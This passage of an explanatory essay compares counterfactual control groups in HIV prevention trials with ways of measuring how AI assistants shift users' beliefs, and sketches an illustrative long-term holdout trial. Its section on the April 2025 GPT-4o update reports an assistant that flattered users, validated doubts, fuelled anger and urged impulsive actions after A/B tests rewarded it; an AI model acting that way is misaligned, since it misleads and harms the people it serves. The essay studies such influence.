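3. Dividing the recent infections by the number of uninfected women, and by the average time for which an infection counts as recent, gives a yearly rate. If that time is about half a year, the rate is 92 / (7,590 × 0.5), or 2.4 infections per 100 person-years. The trial's fuller calculation gave 2.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 3.19.
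4. Eligible women without HIV could then join the trial, which randomly assigned them to lenacapavir, Truvada or a newer daily pill called Descovy.

| Group | Women | New infections | Infections per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| Descovy | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| Truvada | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |
| Background estimate | 8,094 screened | – | 2.41 |

The background rate was hardly needed to show that lenacapavir works, because zero infections is far below the rate in the Truvada group too. It was more useful for interpreting the pill results, because the two pill groups had similar infection rates, which could have meant that both pills worked well or that neither did. The background rate suggests that neither prevented many infections in this trial. Blood samples showed that most of the women took fewer than two pills a week, which explains why. An AI company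 that compares two versions of its assistant and finds no difference has the same problem, but it has no background rate to indicate whether both versions influence users or neither does.

Estimates of small effects depend much more on the background rate than estimates of large ones. Truvada appears to have prevented 30% of infections (1 − 1.69/2.41). If the background rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the figure would be 7%, and at the top it would be 47%. For lenacapavir it would be 100% in every case.

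### What the estimate assumes

A counterfactual placebo works only if the laboratory test dates infections correctly. If the test counts infections as recent for 20% longer than researchers think, the estimated rate will be 20% too high. The women who enrol must also have the same risk as the women screened, and that risk must not change from the months before screening until the trial ends.

*Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials* (Parienti, 2025) compared the background rate with the infection rate among participants who took so few pills that they were essentially unprotected. In PURPOSE 1 the two rates were close, at 2.41 and 2.57. In PURPOSE 2, which mainly enrolled men who have sex with men, they were 2.37 and 3.38, and the second had a wide interval, from 1.51 to 5.85. These results are moderately reassuring about using the background rate in place of a control group.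 But people who skip their pills may differ in other ways from those who take them, and Parienti had to assume how much protection each level of pill-taking gives.

In *Active-Controlled Trial Design for HIV Prevention Trials with a Counterfactual Placebo*, Gao, Janes and colleagues (2024) argue that a trial should still randomise some participants to an established drug. The comparison with that drug remains valid even if the estimate of the background rate is wrong. They also propose a cautious analysis that replaces the background rate with the lower end of its confidence interval.

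### How well borrowed control groups perform

Researchers can also use a control group from outside the trial. The researchers running the PrEPVacc trial in Uganda, Tanzania and South Africa tried to prepare one in advance. While setting up the trial, they recruited 3,255 people at high risk of HIV into a registration cohort and tested them every three months. Over 3,638 person-years, 106 became infected, a rate of 2.9 per 100 person-years.

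The rate fell from 4.3 in 2019 to 1.3 in 2021 and 0.4 in 2022–23. After adjustment for other factors, it fell by 37% a year, while HIV rates in the region were falling by about 10% a year. Kansiime and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the counselling that participants received and the possibility that those at highest risk became infected or dropped out early. The cohort and the trial barely overlapped in time, so the researchers had to guess whether the fall continued. Depending on the assumption, the predicted placebo rate ranged from 1.2 to 3.7. If a treated group had a rate of 1, its drug would seem to prevent 17% of infections under the lowest prediction and 73% under the highest.

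Abaasa, Mayanja and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Groups to Assess Vaccine or Treatment Efficacy in HIV Prevention Trials*, tested borrowed controls where they knew the vaccine had no effect on HIV. In two simulated HIV vaccine trials in Uganda, 572 people received a hepatitis B vaccine. The researchers matched them with people from other studies on characteristics such as age, sex and number of sexual partners. With a perfect control group, the ratio of the two groups' HIV infection rates should be about 1.

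| Source of the borrowed controls | Ratio of infection rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo group of an earlier trial | 1.01 | 0.16 to 4.70 |
| Cohorts followed at the same time | 0.74 | 0.34 to 1.54 |
| Cohorts followed before the trials | 0.48 | 0.20 to 1.04 |

A vaccine that does nothing against HIV would have seemed to prevent about half of infections if the oldest cohorts had served as controls. Abaasa and colleagues conclude that placebo groups from earlier trials make the best substitutes. That is plausible, because people who join trials differ from people who only agree to regular tests, but the evidence is weak. All three intervals include 1, and the interval for the earlier placebo groups is so wide that their result of 1.01 could easily be luck.

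*Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence Among Populations With High Vulnerability* (Gao, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where borrowing goes wrong. It used data on men who have sex with men and transgender people from three studies in Lima. In one of them, Sabes, following people over time gave a rate of 10.9 infections per 100 person-years and the recent-infection test gave 10.4, so the test worked well within a single study.

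The researchers then used the Sabes data to predict the infection rate in a second trial, AMP. Even after they weighted the Sabes participants to resemble those in AMP, the predictions were 11.4 and 12.3, about twice the observed rate of 5.6. If AMP had tested a useless drug and used the Sabes data as the control, the drug would have seemed to prevent about half of infections. The two studies took place in the same city a few years apart, but AMP offered its participants PrEP, and the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

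### Substitutes for people without AI

Researchers who study AI assistants have several possible substitutes for a control group. Each replaces random assignment with an assumption.

| Substitute | Who acts as the control group | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Survey from before release | The same population, earlier | Nothing else changed the answers, or researchers can predict how they would have changed |
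| Staggered release | Places that get the product later | Early and late places would otherwise have changed alike |
| National ban | Neighbouring countries | The ban stops people using assistants, and nothing else happens in only one country |
| Service outage | The same people at other times | The outage doesn't coincide with other events, and users don't switch to a rival |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of unexposed places | The mix would have continued to match the exposed place |

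A survey from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the only one of these that describes a whole population without modern assistants. To allow for other changes since then, researchers often use a difference-in-differences design:

effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Comparing groups with more and less exposure to AI works only if both would have changed by the same amount without it. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) shows how this assumption can fail. It used monthly US data from January 2010 to August 2025 to compare occupations with above-average and below-average exposure to language models. The comparison suggested that exposure raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points and weekly earnings by about $95. But unemployment trends in the two groups already differed before language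 models arrived, so the paper concludes that exposure is unlikely to have caused these increases.

The researchers could detect the problem because they had almost 13 years of earlier data. A company with a single survey from 2022 could not detect it. For example, if young people's trust in newspapers was already falling faster than older people's, a company that compared the two age groups would wrongly blame assistants for the widening gap.

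A staggered release avoids some of this, because places still waiting for the product act as controls for those that already have it. Starting in 2004, Facebook reached some US colleges before others, and it opened to the general public in 2006, according to the American Economic Association. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the order of release with data on students' mental health. It found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health, and that more students reported that poor mental health was affecting their academic work. The paper's evidence suggests that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

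This study looked at how students felt, which is closer to their beliefs than what most natural experiments measure, but it did not measure their opinions about the world. It also benefited from Facebook's early design, which made students wait until the site reached their college. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once. A company can still release new features in some places before others, but people in the places still waiting will already be using an assistant.

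### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was inaccessible in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). Several research teams used the ban as an experiment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day in the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers' total output did not change systematically, though they did slightly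 less routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

The first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a very different result. It used data on about 8,000 professional GitHub users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of developers, found that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The studies used different samples and measures of output, but estimates this far apart are a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

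The ban also didn't stop all AI use in Italy. Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that many did. GitHub's AI coding tool, Copilot, remained available, as did Claude and Google's Bard. This continued AI use reduces the difference between Italy and its neighbours, and none of the three studies of programmers could correct for it precisely, because GitHub data don't show who was using AI.

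*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a better control group. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company and so had the same news to interpret. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, and their forecasts became less accurate. This is the most convincing of the Italian studies because it includes evidence that the ban reduced AI use.

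All four papers measured work, not beliefs. A survey of Italians and Spaniards that April could have measured beliefs, but like any withdrawal experiment, it would have detected only influence that fades during the break. ChatGPT was also just four months old, so the survey couldn't have measured the effects of years of use.

### Outages

An outage is a very short ban that affects every country at once. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that fewer shares changed hands on US stock markets while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the eight outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news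 rather than to place orders.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared each five-minute period of 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell 5.6% during the outages. The paper describes ChatGPT as a "belief homogenizer" because, during outages, measures of disagreement based on trading activity rose and share prices moved together less.

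That conclusion is about investors' beliefs, but the data cover only trades and prices. The paper acknowledges that it has no records of individual accounts or of what investors asked ChatGPT. Investors might disagree more when ChatGPT is down, or the mix of people trading might change. Outages are good evidence that people use an assistant for a task, but they are too short to show how it has changed settled opinions.

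### Synthetic controls need somewhere without assistants

The synthetic control for "delve" was a mix of other words, but researchers can also build one from places. In an invented example, trust in doctors in one country closely matched a mix of 60% of a second country's figure and 40% of a third's every year from 2012 to 2022. If an assistant then launched only in the first country, the same mix would estimate what trust in that country would have been without the assistant. If the mix gave 64 in 2026 and the actual figure was 61, the estimated effect would be −3 points.

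The method works better for studying a ban than for studying the spread of assistants. When Italy banned ChatGPT, many similar countries still had it and could go into the mix. To estimate the effect of having assistants, researchers need countries without them. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was not accessible. No mix of these is likely to match public opinion in France, and China has assistants of its own. AI-written text also crosses borders, so even a country that bans assistants is partly exposed.

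### Why opinions are harder to reconstruct than infections

The HIV researchers had two advantages over researchers who study beliefs. The women screened for PURPOSE 1 were not taking PrEP, so researchers could still find untreated people in the same places at the same time. A blood sample can also show that an infection probably happened within about the past six months, whereas no test can show when someone formed a view of immigration or whether an assistant contributed to it.

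Infection rates also tend to change slowly. If a rate fell by 10% a year, a figure from four years ago would be too high by about half, but that error would not hide the difference between 2.41 and zero. Opinions, however, can change within weeks after a war, an election or a scandal, and assistants may shift them by only a few points.

Suppose a country's average answer to a question drifts by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over t years the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √t, so after four years it is 4 points. A baseline from late 2022 would then be wrong by more than 4 points about a third of the time. If assistants had moved the average by 3 points, nobody could reliably distinguish that from ordinary drift, even by surveying the entire population in both years. An old baseline would work better for questions on which opinion is more stable, such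 as whether people would see a doctor about chest pain.

Before relying on an old baseline, researchers can test it on a period for which they know the true effect, as Abaasa and colleagues did with the hepatitis vaccine. For example, researchers could use surveys up to 2018 to predict opinions in mid-2022. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so its true effect over those four years was zero. If the method still gives an estimate of 4 points, a 4-point estimate for 2022 to 2026 is not evidence that assistants changed anyone's mind.

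## How could an AI company set up a control population now?

An AI company can still decide which of its future users get which version of its assistant, although it can't go back to 2022 and survey people who had never used one. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. Before launching a new version of ChatGPT, it runs an A/B test that compares a small number of users who get the new version with users of the old one.

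### A test that rewarded flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had done well in such a test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

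The A/B test had compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, one version won the tests because its users came back more often, and return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

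The problem was what the test measured, not its control group. The test was probably right that people preferred the new version, but people tend to like flattery, so these measures could not show that it was doing harm. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so the test partly measured the same thing the model was trained to improve. A survey could have asked whether users had become more certain that they were right, or whether the assistant had told them anything unwelcome. About 1,600 answers per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

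OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing changes one at a time can miss this, but a holdout that measures their combined effect might detect it. The company's first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time.

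OpenAI promised to test new versions for sycophancy, to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests look good, and to improve its A/B tests. Its list of changes doesn't mention a long holdout or surveys of what users believe. It also promised to let some volunteers try versions early, but they will not be a control group because they choose to take part.

Sigerson and colleagues, some of whom work at Google and Meta, give no example of a long experiment on an assistant. A company could be running one without having announced it.

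### An illustrative trial

The following trial is an illustration, not any company's plan. It would work like this:

1. The company invites adults who have just opened an account, before they send their first message. It tells them that they may get a different version of the assistant for two years, that they won't know which, and that they can leave at any time.
2. Those who agree answer a survey about politics, trust in doctors, loneliness and how they check facts. It also asks which other assistants they have used.
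3. The software randomly assigns them to three equal groups.
4. Everyone gets the same survey by email after 6, 12 and 24 months, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
5. A new cohort joins every year and goes through the same steps.

| Group | Version | What a comparison with the first group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Every update as it launches | – |
| Frozen | The version from the day they joined, plus safety fixes | The other changes made over two years |
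| Less agreeable | Every update, but with less tendency to agree with users' opinions | The assistant's agreeableness |

The third group tests the behaviour that caused problems in 2025, which is also easier to withhold than memory. The ethical conditions for withholding an assistant, including the exclusion of people at high risk, apply to all three groups.

The yearly cohorts show whether a result holds for more than one generation of models. Their first surveys also show how opinion is changing among people who have not yet used this assistant. Comparing those newcomers with people who joined a year earlier would give only weak evidence about the effect of a year's use, because late joiners differ from early ones and many will already have used a rival assistant.

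This trial would not have caught the GPT-4o update, which was live for only a few days. A company needs short A/B tests with better questions to prevent such launches, and a long trial to find changes that build up slowly.

### How many people it would take

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. That is 0.4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. If users are evenly split on a policy, a shift of this size would change the minds of about 0.8% of them, or 4 million people at a service with 500 million users.

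The sample-size formula used for the earlier trials gives about 39,000 people per group for this trial if the groups stay fully separate. But some of the frozen group will use a rival's latest assistant. If 95% of the current group and 60% of the frozen group use an up-to-date assistant from any company, the difference in uptake is 0.35, and the trial needs about 320,000 people per group.

A large company has that many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A holdout of 0.5%, the share of users that Facebook keeps free of ads, would have contained 2.5 million people. But if only 3% of them answered a survey, as in Facebook's ad-free group, the company would get 75,000 answers. That would be enough if the two groups were perfectly separated, but far too few if their uptake differed by 0.35.

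In the illustrative trial, the company recruits people before assigning them to groups, so it has to invite many more than it needs. The table assumes 3% of those invited join and half of those answer the final survey.

| Uptake difference | Final answers needed per group | People who must join | People the company must invite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 | 78,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.8 | 61,000 | 123,000 | 4.1 million |
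| 0.35 | 320,000 | 640,000 | 21 million |

Even the last row is feasible for the largest service. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million to about 1.2 billion between April 2025 and December 2026, or roughly 35 million a month. At that rate, inviting 64 million new users for all three groups would take about two months. At $10 per completed survey, the first and last surveys would cost about $3.5 million in the best case and $29 million in the worst. Facebook's ad-free group probably costs the company far more.

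Surveying people before they start also makes the comparison more precise, because researchers can adjust for existing differences of opinion. If r is the correlation between people's first and last answers, the required sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51%, or 20,000 people per group instead of 39,000.

Asking about many topics uses up most of this saving. A company that tests 20 questions at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the versions have identical effects. Dividing the threshold by 20 prevents most false alarms but nearly doubles the required sample, to about 75,000 per group, or 38,000 with the saving from the first survey.

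### Leakage, missing answers and old models

A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose 52% of the current group and 48% of the frozen group answer the last survey. If the opinions of the extra respondents in the current group differ from the others' by a quarter of a standard deviation, the groups will appear to differ by 0.02 standard deviations even if the assistant has influenced nobody. This false difference is as large as the effect the trial is meant to detect.

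Keeping response rates high and equal across groups is therefore more important than adding another 100,000 people. CloudResearch's *How OpenAI Ran a Month-Long Study with a Thousand Participants* reports that more than 80% of participants stayed in the MIT and OpenAI trial for its full month. CloudResearch sells recruitment services, so it has an interest in advertising this figure. The trial was also much shorter than a two-year study. In Folk and Dunn's survey, fewer than half of the participants completed all four questionnaires over a year. A company could pay more for the last survey than for the first, and telephone a random sample of those who don't reply to find out how they differ from those who do.

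To correct for leakage, the company must also know who uses rival assistants. It could ask everyone, then audit a random sample, for example by paying people to share their phones' records of time spent in each app. Auditing about 2,800 people per group would be enough to measure the difference in uptake to within 2 percentage points. If that difference were 0.35, an error of that size would change the corrected effect by only about 6%. Wrong answers and questions that measure the wrong thing are greater dangers than a small sample. The survey should ask about use in the past week and about total use since joining, because the PLCO trial showed how much such figures can differ.

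Leakage will probably get worse as the frozen version ages. Suppose its true effect grows from 0.01 standard deviations after one year to 0.02 after two, while the uptake difference falls from 0.8 to 0.35. The measured difference, by the dilution formula, would be 0.008 after one year and 0.007 after two. The second year would make the effect slightly harder to detect, so a company might do better to freeze each version for only a year.

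The third constraint is maintaining the old versions. With yearly cohorts and two years of follow-up, the company has to keep two frozen versions working at a time. It also has to decide which parts to freeze. The model and its standing instructions should stay the same, but the search tool should probably stay current, since people would stop using an assistant that knows nothing about this year's election.

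Some safety fixes to an old model take longer than others. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced much of the harm from a ChatGPT update by changing the system prompt, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model. A prompt change is quick, but it can affect other behaviour, so the company should test each fix on the frozen version and record the date.

The less agreeable version needs even more work, because the company must rebuild it for every update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. After each one, the company would have had to check that the less agreeable version still agreed with users less often than the standard version and differed in little else.

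### Who should hold the assignment list?

If the company controls the list of who is in which group, it could move people after seeing early results, or drop groups that look bad. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. A university team or a similar independent group could prevent most of it:

1. The company sends the independent group a list of coded account numbers for everyone who has joined.
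2. Only then does the independent group choose the label for the hash, which determines each account's group. The company can't favour one group by deciding whom to enrol, because the list is already closed.
3. The company's software uses the label to give each account its version.
4. The independent group sends out the surveys and keeps the answers under the coded numbers. The company keeps the conversations.
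5. When the trial ends, the independent group publishes the results and gives the label to an auditor, who can recalculate every assignment and check that nobody has moved.

This also reduces the privacy risk, since neither side holds both a person's conversations and their political opinions. It doesn't prove that the company gave each group the right version, but the independent group could check this by running test accounts in each group and comparing the replies they get.

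The independent group should register its questions and planned analysis before the first results arrive, and the contract should give it the right to publish whatever it finds. The company could have a month to ask the group to remove personal data or security details.

### What outside assessors can do now

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and two organisations that test AI models, Apollo Research and Transluce.

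Three of these arrangements show what the terms allow.

| Arrangement | Team | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; claims based on talks with staff need its confirmation or independent evidence |
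| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The terms can differ even between projects involving the same two organisations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted information.

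Some of these terms would suit a trial of how AI assistants influence their users. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

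Other terms would be a problem. A less agreeable version that only trial participants could use might count as an internal-only model, and a rule like Transluce's would then prevent anyone from publishing that group's results. Six weeks or four months is also far too short for a two-year trial, so the trial's contract would have to stay in force even if the company's management changed.

OpenAI's critics think its assessors have too little access for their current work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships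 over time. An independent group testing how an assistant influences its users would need Slack less, but it would need reliable records of every change to each version of the assistant.

The larger gap is in what the assessors study, since none of the announced projects includes a control group of users. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, among other things, but those tests concern what a model does and not what its users later believe. Anthropic's published work with METR also concerns the risks of its models.

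### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

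A control group could provide evidence on the part of the test about what people would otherwise have decided, but not on whether the technique was manipulative.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access. But neither the Act nor the code requires a company to maintain a control group. A company can probably meet the code's requirements on manipulation with short tests of persuasion, which do not measure cumulative influence.

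### Objections from companies

The GPT-4o update suggests that a company's existing A/B tests may not be enough to protect users. But it is as much a reason to ask better questions in short tests as to run a two-year trial.

Cost is a more serious objection, mainly because engineers would have to maintain the old versions. Their work costs nearly as much for 40,000 people as for 400,000. A company that can't afford both alternative versions could drop the frozen one and keep the less agreeable one, which leaks less. It could also randomise small behaviours within conversations. This requires no separate version but reveals little about effects that take years to build up.

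Lawyers may worry that a bad result would end up in court, as Project Mercury's did. An independent trial makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the result, though the result could still be used in court. Regulators could help by treating a registered and published trial as a sign of good faith, without excusing any harm it reveals.

A company could also object that its staff might use the results to make the assistant more persuasive. Keeping the surveys separate from the conversations doesn't prevent this, because even a published average could show that a particular behaviour changes people's minds. The contract could prohibit using individual answers for training or advertising, but staff would still know what the averages showed.

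Finally, the first company to run such a trial would publish its assistant's faults while its rivals published nothing. This is a good reason for several companies to run the trial together, using the same survey and independent group. They could then ask participants for permission to match their accounts across companies, which would measure the use of rival assistants much more accurately than asking people to remember it.
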